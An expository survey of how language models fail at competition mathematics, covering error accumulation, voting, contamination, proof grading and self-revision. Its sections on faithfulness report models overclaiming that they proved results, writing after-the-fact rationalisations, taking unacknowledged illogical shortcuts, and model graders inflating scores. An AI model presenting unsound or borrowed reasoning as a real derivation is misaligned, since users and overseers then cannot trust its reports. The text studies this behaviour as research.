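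In other tasks too, errors can become more likely after earlier mistakes or as the output gets longer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predict the last digit of an answer better after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones, even though the last digit does not depend on them. In *LongProc* (2025), a test of long procedural outputs, the error rate per entry generally rose with length. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then fell faster than it would with a constant error rate.

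Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this weakness in the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But they began a new chain at each turn, without access to their earlier reasoning, and their chains did not refer back to earlier answers. The result therefore gives little evidence of how an error affects the chain a model is still writing.

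### How often a chain recovers from an error

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied how errors early in a reasoning chain relate to the accuracy of its final answer. They had two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, each generate 64 chains for each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had the model give an answer from that step alone. When the DeepSeek model's early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full chain was 40% lower on average. Part of the drop occurs because hard problems make both answers more likely to be wrong. The drop persisted within groups of problems of similar difficulty, but the groups were broad, so differences in difficulty may still explain some of it.

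A second experiment avoids this problem. Liao and colleagues started new chains with a finished, correct solution, leaving out the statement of the answer. For comparison, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the same text. The change lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%, so the models recovered from the planted error about a third of the time. A repair rate of 30% would raise the success rate in the 50-step example only from 61% to 70%.

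A wrong number in an otherwise complete solution may be unusually hard to notice, because the model has little work left that could reveal a contradiction. On a separate set of problems with faulty first steps, which Liao and colleagues also built, the performance of eight open reasoning models fell by at most 11.4%. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that Grok 4, a larger model, caught some but not all of its own mistakes. Models can repair errors, but how often they do depends heavily on the kind of error.

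### Ways a chain fails

The simplest failure is an arithmetic or algebra slip in an otherwise sound plan. In the problem that asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1, a model might miscalculate 3⁴ · 7 as 561 instead of 567. It would then include 561 in the sum and answer 664 instead of 103.

A derivation can fail because it misses a case, even when every line is correct. For example, suppose a model has to solve (x² − 5x + 5)^(x² − 9x + 20) = 1 in whole numbers. A power equals 1 if the base is 1, which gives x = 1 and 4, or if the exponent is 0 and the base is not, which gives x = 4 and 5. A derivation that stops there finds three solutions but misses x = 2 and 3, where the base is −1 and the exponent is even. Some AIME problems consist largely of keeping track of cases like these. *ai did well on the 2025 aime*, a post on the blog lemmata, describes two that need patience and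 double-checking but no advanced technique, and reports that only OpenAI's models solved them in all four attempts.

A model that misreads a condition may correctly solve a different problem. *Magenta* (2026), which describes a system that combines ordinary reasoning with machine-checked proofs, records a reasoning chain in which the model copied 17017 as 107017. The correct number is 7 · 11 · 13 · 17, but none of those primes divides 107017. In another chain, the model solved a problem for N = 1000 instead of N = 10,000.

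Models also generalise from small cases. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The maximum appears to double with each added point, but six points give 31 regions, and ten give 256 instead of the 512 that doubling predicts. Checking small cases is a good way to find a conjecture, but a model doesn't have to prove it on an exam that marks only the answer.

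A derivation can go wrong before any calculation begins if it commits to a wrong approach. Suppose x, y and z are non-negative numbers with sum 3, and the problem asks for the largest value of x²y + y²z + z²x. Because the expression looks balanced, a derivation may start from the assumption that the maximum occurs when all three are equal, which gives 3. The true maximum is 4, at x = 2, y = 1, z = 0. Rechecking the arithmetic would not catch the error, because the expression does equal 3 at x = y = z = 1.

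Finally, a chain may run out of tokens. To count the sequences of ten coin tosses without two heads in a row, a model could list all 1,024 sequences. At 15 tokens per sequence, the list would need over 15,000 tokens and overrun an 8,192-token limit. Adding the two previous counts to get the next one (2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) gives the answer, 144, in a few lines. An overrun like this results from both the token limit and the choice of a slow method.

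These categories overlap. Under the definitions in *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, a missed case could count as either a reasoning error or a modelling error. Percentages from studies with different categories are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Which failures are most common

Strong models make too few mistakes on the AIME for a useful count. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score of 90% leaves three wrong answers to study. The largest recent count, in *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), uses harder problems that require proofs. Ten recent models each wrote four solutions to 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A language model graded the proofs, and people who audited 50 of its decisions accepted 45. The table sorts the 2,945 proofs that did not get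 full marks by their main fault, and shows separately the 174 of these that GPT-5.5 wrote.

| Main fault | All ten models (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the central idea | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| Wrong target or wrong final value | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| False lemma | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| Faulty induction | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Unjustified leap | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Missed cases | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Other mathematical error | 2.4 | 1.7 |
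| Missing or ungradable proof | 11.0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the ten models, but almost half of its failures came from missing the central idea. Slips have no category of their own, so some may be counted in the second row, which includes wrong final values. These problems also require more inventiveness than most AIME questions.

*Magenta* classifies 14 errors that K2-Horizon-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, made on the 2026 AIME. Four were misreadings or copying errors, four were unsupported steps, three were mistakes in arithmetic, algebra or counting, and one was an invalid construction. Two came from the system's attempts to repair its machine-checked proofs. With so few errors, the ranking of the categories could easily be due to chance, but slips clearly don't account for most of them.

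Engineering problems show a different pattern. For *EngTrace* (2025), three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models. Most errors by GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 were calculation errors. The experts chose the first category that applied from a list ending with calculation, so the count of calculation errors is more likely too low than too high. Conceptual errors were more common on harder problems. Models seem to make mostly slips when the method is familiar, but mostly fail through missing or wrong ideas when finding the method is the hard part.

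Reasoning models have also become very reliable at simple steps. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, released in 2025, could add up 2,176 values in one go with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected them, it would make about one slip per 10,000 additions. An AIME solution needs far fewer elementary operations than that, so slips alone are unlikely to explain many of the best models' failures.

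### Where failures begin, and why wrong chains are long

Liao and colleagues' results suggest that early errors are the most harmful. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a test of seven ways of interfering with the chains of open reasoning models, in which early interference also did more damage. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first visible contradiction may come well after the mistake that caused it, which can make the mistake hard to find. In the coin-tossing problem, a wrong rule for the counts might look plausible until the model compares it with a full list.

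Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, used a language model to label 177,687 steps in 931 reasoning chains on AIME problems. In failed chains, guesses and analogies tended to come later and with weaker justification, while successful chains more often included recalling and reorganising intermediate results. The finding is tentative because the differences were small, and the intervals from a subset that experts labelled by hand all include zero. It is consistent with a model that lacks the central idea and keeps trying others.

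Such a search would also make wrong chains longer than right ones, and several studies report this pattern. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens and right answers under 3,000, though harder problems account for part of the gap. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared chains for the same problem, using ten chains for each of 150 problems from five sets. Wrong chains were on average 5,541 tokens longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the gap widens with difficulty and is especially wide on the AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a stronger link between length and error after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

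Accumulating errors would also make long chains fail more often, so the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted R1's chains for individual AIME 2024 problems by length and found that, on several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. If errors simply accumulated, accuracy would fall from the start. A better explanation is that a problem needs a certain amount of work, and when a chain goes far beyond that amount, the model is usually stuck.

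### Returning to the same wrong solution

A model can also get stuck across several attempts. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another grades it, and the first revises it. The revisions may make no progress while the grader keeps finding flaws, which they call a cognitive plateau, or settle on a wrong solution that the grader accepts, which they call a cognitive well. They cite a test of an earlier system in which the grader gave solutions to 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems full marks five times each, although most of the solutions were completely wrong.

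One solution included a statement that it was incomplete, yet the grader accepted it in 6 of 20 repeated checks. The grader was apparently judging only the partial results. After Dang and colleagues deleted the statement, the grader rejected the solution every time.

Dang and colleagues also suspected that a flawed proof biases a model's judgement of the smaller claims within it. They took 73 claims from such attempts and asked Gemini 3 Flash to prove or disprove each one. It succeeded on 30 when given the claim alone and on 25 when also given the original problem and two earlier attempts. With this added material, it failed on 20 of the original 30, so it must have succeeded on 15 that it had failed on alone. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 about half the time. The longer prompt might also have made the task harder, regardless of its content. The experiment therefore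 gives only weak support to the idea that wrong proofs mislead the model, though the wells themselves are real.

### Random and systematic errors

The most important fact about an error, for any method of repair, is whether the model would make it again. An error is random if another chain of reasoning for the same problem would probably avoid it, and systematic if most chains share it. Writing 561 for 567 is probably random, while assuming that x, y and z are equal could be systematic, since the assumption looks equally plausible on every attempt.

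Zhang and colleagues found both occasional and repeated failures. Of the 50 problems that asked for an explicit construction, GPT-5.5 solved 21 in all four attempts, 13 in only some attempts and 16 in none. On at least eight of the other 50 problems, none of the 40 solutions from the ten models earned full marks. Repeated failure alone does not prove that the solutions share a mistake, because they could fail in different ways.

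That difference determines whether voting helps. The earlier model, which solves 15 problems with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, has a pass@1 of 50% either way. If the wrong chains on each hard problem scatter over many answers, none of which reaches 10%, the right answer is the most common one, and a vote among enough chains would raise the score to 100%. If the wrong chains on each hard problem all give the same answer, the score would stay at 50% however many chains are sampled.

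Arbuzov and colleagues hold that errors on decisive tokens differ from sample to sample, which would usually scatter the wrong answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) measured how concentrated wrong answers are on problems where the most common answer was wrong. The leading wrong answer accounted for about two thirds to three quarters of all wrong answers, according to median estimates for different models. Selecting only these problems biases the result towards concentration, but they are also the problems on which voting fails.

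*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If the correctness of any two votes has correlation γ, then n votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. The paper also proves that if a shared cause makes each voter more likely wrong than right on some problems, a majority vote among ever more voters will still lose those problems.

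*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports negative correlations for several open models on olympiad-level problems and concludes that a model's repeated attempts tend to make different errors. But its formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N votes, whatever the votes are, so eight votes always give −0.143. The paper's scores suggest that shared errors matter. With up to eight votes per problem, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs, while its pass@20 was about 45.5. Some of the gap must come from problems where none of the votes was right, and the rest from problems where a wrong answer got more votes than the right one.

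Using different models reduces shared errors but does not always remove them. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems, but they did on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Four of those six were genuine shared mistakes. In one of these four, all the models made the same assumption about how a wheel speeds up and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

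Systematic errors limit the other methods for the same reason. A model that rereads its own chain will probably find a random slip more easily than an assumption it would make again. When a wrong answer wins a vote, training on it makes that answer more probable in later chains. Reinforcement learning with the official answers avoids this, but GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every sampled chain is wrong. Correcting such an error requires either a rare chain that takes a different approach or outside information, such as a reference solution.

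## Right answers reached by invalid or borrowed reasoning

AIME marking checks only whether the final answer is right, not whether the written derivation is valid or whether it produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps are the ones that led the model to its answer. A chain that openly records a guess can be faithful without being valid. If a model reproduces an answer from its training data and then writes a correct proof of it, the proof is valid but the chain isn't faithful.

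Suppose a problem asks how many regions 40 straight lines divide the plane into if no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. A model could count 2, 4, 7 and 11 regions for one to four lines, find that the increases are 2, 3 and 4, and continue the pattern to reach 821, which is correct. The pattern continues because the nth line crosses the earlier lines at n − 1 different points, which cut it into n pieces that each split one region in two, but the model has not shown this. In the problem about points on a circle, extending a pattern in the same way gives 512 regions for ten points instead of 256. The reasoning is equally incomplete in both cases, but a program that compares answers marks 821 correct and 512 wrong.

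### How often a right answer had a sound solution

People have to read the solutions to find out how common such answers are. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) used 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. Seven graders, all former national olympiad medallists or people with doctoral training in fields such as mathematics, judged solutions by five models from 2024 and early 2025. They accepted a solution as correct only if it addressed every part of the problem and had no significant errors. The table covers only the problems that ask for a final answer.

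| Model | Right final answers (%) | Fully correct solutions among the right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 48.3 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 35.0 | 0 |
| o1 | 30.8 | 12.5 |

These percentages are based on few solutions. The graders accepted 3.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions across all problem types, which is impossible with 455 solutions, since 17 would be 3.7% and 18 would be 4.0%. They probably read about 100 per model. The figures in the last column could come from as few as one sound solution among eight right answers for o1 and two among 14 for o3-mini. The differences between models therefore mean little, but all five clearly gave many more right answers than sound solutions.

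Among the errors the graders recorded, generalising from examples and finding a solution by trial and error were more common on problems with a final answer. On problems without one, the models more often invented facts or proposed a method without justifying it. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the first pattern with the problem of finding all functions satisfying f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and stops. These are the only solutions, but the response does not prove this.

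IMO shortlist problems are much harder than AIME questions, and on easier problems more of the right answers should come from sound solutions. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes some easier problems. The researchers collected solutions to 146 problems with final answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models from early 2025. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning, and each judgement went through three rounds of review.

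| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| High-school olympiad problems from an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only about half of those answers came with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning was rarer on harder problems, and none of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems had it, though 13 answers are too few for a precise estimate. Even if a fifth of such answers had sound reasoning, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 13.

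Guo and colleagues also warn that 57.7% of the forum solutions, which come from a dataset that developers use for fine-tuning, contain flawed reasoning. This seems to be a mistake, because in their results 57.7% is the share of right answers that had sound reasoning (30 of 52). The flawed share would then be 42.3%, which is still high for solutions that other models may learn from.

### The US olympiad in 2025

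A model trained to produce right answers may leave out arguments that it could have given. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore explicitly asked models for complete proofs. They used the six problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each worth seven points. The AIME is a qualifying exam for the USAMO. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, and eventually 11 models attempted each problem four times. Two experts marked every solution.

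The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini averaged between 8 and 10.3, and the other seven models averaged 2.0 or less. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven models earned full marks. o3-mini averaged 0.9 points, or about 2%, although Balunović and colleagues measured its accuracy on that year's AIME at 48% to 87%, depending on how much reasoning it did.

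Petrov and colleagues note that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, while the models almost always claimed that they had, except in two attempts where o3 conceded that it had no rigorous solution. In many attempts, the models claimed that a pattern seen in small cases held in general. Training on final answers also affected the proofs. On a problem that asked for all positive integers k with a certain property, QwQ worked out that every even number qualifies, then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Grading only the final answer would have given no credit for this largely correct deduction, which is the opposite error from crediting a right answer reached by invalid reasoning.

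Results improved during 2025, but models still scored higher on final answers than on proofs. Balunović and colleagues tested six models on the IMO in July. GPT-5, which scored 95% on the AIME, came first with 38%, three points short of a bronze medal. For each problem, GPT-5 made 32 attempts and submitted the proof it rated best. One of the human graders looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection.

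### The US olympiad in 2026

A year later, the same research group tested models on the 2026 USAMO. The table shows the scores Dekoninck and colleagues report, alongside each model's average on their retired final-answer tests, which include the AIME, HMMT and a set of much harder problems. The USAMO scores are consistent with four attempts per problem.

| Model | Final-answer tests (%) | USAMO 2026 (%) |
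|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 |

The best models can therefore write valid proofs for problems well above the level of the AIME, so the 2025 result no longer holds for them. But high answer scores still did not guarantee good proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve almost all of the 2026 AIME, yet on the USAMO Gemini lost about a quarter of the marks and DeepSeek about two fifths. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points lower on proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues caution that contests of this size show the progress of the field but cannot rank models reliably.

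The grading was partly automatic. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, and the team had to revise most of these substantially, since some rejected minor variations of valid approaches. Gemini also rewrote all the proofs in a uniform format. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked each proof, using code to check calculations. If their marks were within two points of each other (the team intended one, but a bug allowed two), the proof received the lowest of the three. Otherwise each judge read all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest new mark counted. Finally, people reviewed every solution.

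Taking the lowest mark makes up for judges that are too generous. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs scored 47.0% after human review, but Gemini had given them 66.1% and Opus itself 58.9%. Gemini gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with 74.4% after review. Self-preference bias cannot fully explain these gaps, because Gemini overrated Opus's proofs by more than its own. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge, scoring within 0.6 points of the reviewed result for all three models, and the combined jury was equally close.

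This agreement is weaker evidence of the judges' accuracy because the reviewers could read the judges' explanations while they worked. On the two geometry problems, many proofs consisted of pages of algebra, and the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every error. A proof would therefore have lost no marks for a mistake that all three missed. Small differences in the wording of a marking scheme also caused grading errors by the judges, and much of their disagreement with people.

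Still, automatic grading had improved a lot since the previous year. In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, models picked the correct one of two solutions 46% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Petrov and colleagues tried o3-mini and Claude 3.7 as graders for the 2025 USAMO, and the models inflated some scores about 20-fold, even when given a marking scheme and a verified solution. A third grader, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

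Results from another contest, graded by people rather than models, confirm the progress. The organisers of the Putnam, the main US mathematics competition for undergraduates, had their official graders mark AI solutions to the December 2025 papers. The graders knew the solutions came from AI but not which model had written them. An open DeepSeek model, run in a program that had it check and revise its proofs, scored 86%. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, this would have placed it among the top three human participants.

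### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A grader can check that a proof is valid by reading it, but can't tell from the text whether the model used that proof to reach its answer. Because a model's internal computation is hard to observe, researchers look for inconsistent behaviour instead. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Each model answered every question ten times.

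Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model almost always answered no, for the correct reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. In the example the paper prints, the stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. The model seems to have been biased towards "no" and to have produced a reason to fit.

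Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower on one version than on the other, and its errors went in the direction it favoured on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may instead change which facts the model recalls. But further tests found traces of the bias in the models' internal states before they began to write, which supports the view that the answer came before the reasoning.

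Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithful reasoning on hard mathematics problems from the Putnam competition. They defined an "unfaithful illogical shortcut" as a clearly illogical step that a model uses to reach a correct but unjustified conclusion. The model must not admit the jump in its chain of thought, and it must call the step illogical when asked about it separately. They found such shortcuts in leading models of the time, including reasoning models. In the example with 40 lines, extending the pattern and writing "so the nth line clearly adds n regions" could count as a shortcut, but writing "assuming the pattern continues" would not.

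Even this strict definition does not establish what caused the answer. A model may approve a step while solving a problem and reject it later because its judgements are unstable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found this instability in a different setting. They had 24 models write short proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check. Even the strongest models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference by itself. An invalid step is good evidence that the written argument did not establish the answer, but weaker evidence that the model reached the answer by some hidden route.

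### Answers the model may have seen before

A model can reach a right answer from memory without showing it. This can happen when a test is contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. Balunović and colleagues also count an indirect form of contamination, in which developers choose settings or model versions by their scores on the test. Either form can raise a score without making the model better at new problems.

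Their remedy is to test models on new competitions, within a few hours to a few days of each contest, and to flag any model released after the contest date. A model finished before the contest cannot have trained on the official problems, but it may have seen similar ones. An internet search found close matches for eight of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME and for one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem was to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. This means that b + 7 divides 9b + 7, and someone had already asked exactly that on Quora. Most of the eight were easy problems that capable models would have solved anyway, so the effect on scores was probably small.

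Balunović and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 AIME papers, which had been online for a year, with their scores on the 2025 papers. Because one year's exam may be easier, they used human results as a reference. If students at a given percentile scored higher in 2024, they expected a model at that level to do the same. Most models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 papers than this comparison predicted. A preview version of QwQ-32B exceeded the prediction by nearly 60%, presumably relative to the expected score, since it solved only a third of the 2025 problems. On the less well-known HMMT, models exceeded the prediction by much less.

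The adjustment assumes that what makes an exam harder for students also makes it harder for models. This is doubtful because Microsoft's tests on four decades of AIME papers found large swings between years for no obvious reason. The small gap on HMMT still makes contamination the more likely explanation. But memory accounts for only part of the models' success. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both came out before the 2025 AIME, and they reached 82% and 87% on it in four runs each at their best reported settings.

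### The case of Qwen2.5

Stronger evidence comes from models that can recite test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models continue problems from only the beginning. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", which matches the MATH-500 problem word for word, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing its first 60%. Each model had one attempt and chose the most probable token at every step.

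| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Many of these cannot be solved from the part it saw, so it must have recalled the rest of those problems from memory. It did much worse on tests that appeared after its release, which also suggests memorization. The model could complete six of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025.

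This matters for research on training methods, because much of it uses Qwen2.5 models. Some teams had reported that reinforcement learning improved these models even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but the same training did little for Llama or harmed it. They built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which cannot have been in any training data. On that test, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

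Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards helped the model retrieve what it had memorised, but their experiments do not rule out other causes. The new test differs from MATH-500 in both age and type of task, since it involves calculating long expressions instead of solving competition problems. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the prompt. The untrained model did far worse with the official chat format than without it, and much of the apparent improvement only brought it back to the level it could reach without the format.

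The result helps explain why Oat-Zero and LIMR, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat that model on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025 when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them. We would expect this pattern if training had made memorized problems easier to recall. A gain for a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 is therefore poor evidence for any method unless it also appears on a later exam.

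### What an answer score can show in late 2026

Contamination is harder to rule out for the newest models, because most of them came out after the latest exam. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's score of 99.2% in June 2026, four months after that year's AIME. Tests that change every month give better evidence. Dekoninck and colleagues now take questions with definite answers from the previous month's mathematics papers, and drop each set after three months. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 90% and 97% on the sets from August to October 2026. Models have almost always scored consistently on sets from before and after their release, so there is no serious doubt that the leading models can find right answers to new problems.

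How much a score reveals about valid reasoning depends on how often a model can get an answer right without a sound solution. Suppose it soundly solves a share s of the problems and gets a share g of the rest right by guesswork or flawed arguments. Its score is then

score = s + (1 − s)g

In *Right Is Not Enough*, about 40% of solutions were sound but 80% of final answers were right, so about two thirds of the unsound solutions still reached the right answer. If the same fraction held for a model that scores 98% on the AIME, 94% of its solutions would be sound, and 96% of its right answers would rest on sound solutions. If 90% of its unsound solutions reached the right answer, only 80% of its solutions would be sound. Nobody has measured this fraction for the leading models on the AIME, but their results on the USAMO and Putnam make it plausible that the best of them produce a high share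 of sound solutions.

The strongest models have also become more likely to disclose when they have not proved something. Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. On the August 2026 set, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof; 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 stated that the model could not prove it. The model also labelled all 13 of its wrong answers on the August final-answer questions as guesses. Other models are less reliable. No open model has scored above 66.7% on the false statements, which is the score a model would get by always declining to give a proof. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40% and 54% on them, although it got at least 82% on the final-answer questions.

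The most demanding test requires proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of 53 recent theorems and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%, although GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher on final answers. A proof that passes is certainly valid, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have produced a correct argument in ordinary mathematical language and been unable to express it in Lean.

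Most studies of revision, voting and self-distillation rely on small open models, and guesswork can account for much more of these models' scores. A model that solves 30% of problems soundly (s = 0.3) and reaches the right answer without sound reasoning on 30% of the rest (g = 0.3) scores 51%. If a new method raised g to 0.4 and left s alone, the score would rise to 58%, though the model would solve no more problems soundly. More runs or a newer exam would confirm the gain but not show where it came from. Researchers would have to grade a sample of the written solutions from before and after the change to find out.

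## Asking a model to revise its own answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the term "intrinsic self-correction" to cases where the model has only the problem and its own output to work from. Many procedures that researchers have called self-correction also give the model outside information.

Revising an answer with outside help doesn't count as intrinsic self-correction. Suppose a model has answered 82 to the divisor problem. The user could help by saying that 82 is wrong, or by adding that the error is in the third sentence. Letting the model run a program that lists the divisors of 9! would also help, because the output would show whether 82 is right. A less obvious form of help is a script that compares each answer with the official one and stops asking for revisions once they match. The model never sees the official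 answer, but the script prevents it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The rechecking that reasoning models do unprompted, before they answer, is a separate subject.

### Spoiled and repaired answers

Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy before revision, s the share of right answers that revision spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. A revised answer is right either because the model was right and kept its answer, which has probability a(1 − s), or because it was wrong and repaired it, which has probability (1 − a)r. Therefore

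new accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derive the same identity in terms of the share of right answers kept. With s = 5% and r = 15%, a model at 50% rises to 55%, but a model at 80% falls to 79%. Revision helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than as, or

r / s > a / (1 − a)

Revision raises the accuracy of a model that is right 50% of the time if the share of wrong answers it repairs exceeds the share of right answers it spoils. The repair rate has to be more than four times the spoiling rate at 80% accuracy, nine times at 90% and 49 times at 98%. The requirement gets stricter as models improve because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to repair, since a better model no longer makes the easy ones.

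For fixed rates, the break-even accuracy is r/(r + s), or 75% in the example. If the rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move every model's accuracy toward 75%, whether it started at 50% or 80%.

A model can have a high repair rate without finding its errors. The model in the earlier example solves 15 problems with probability 0.9 and another 15 with probability 0.1. If it ignored its first answers and solved each problem again from scratch, it would repair 18% of its wrong answers and spoil 18% of its right ones, so its accuracy would stay at 50%.

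Yang and colleagues measured both rates for 11 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. They asked each question again after the model had answered. The table shows five of the models, with the break-even accuracy calculated from their rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy |
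|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 61.2 | 60.9 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 58 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.0 | 78.1 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 4.4 | 33.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Chat | 95.7 | 95.9 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 99 |

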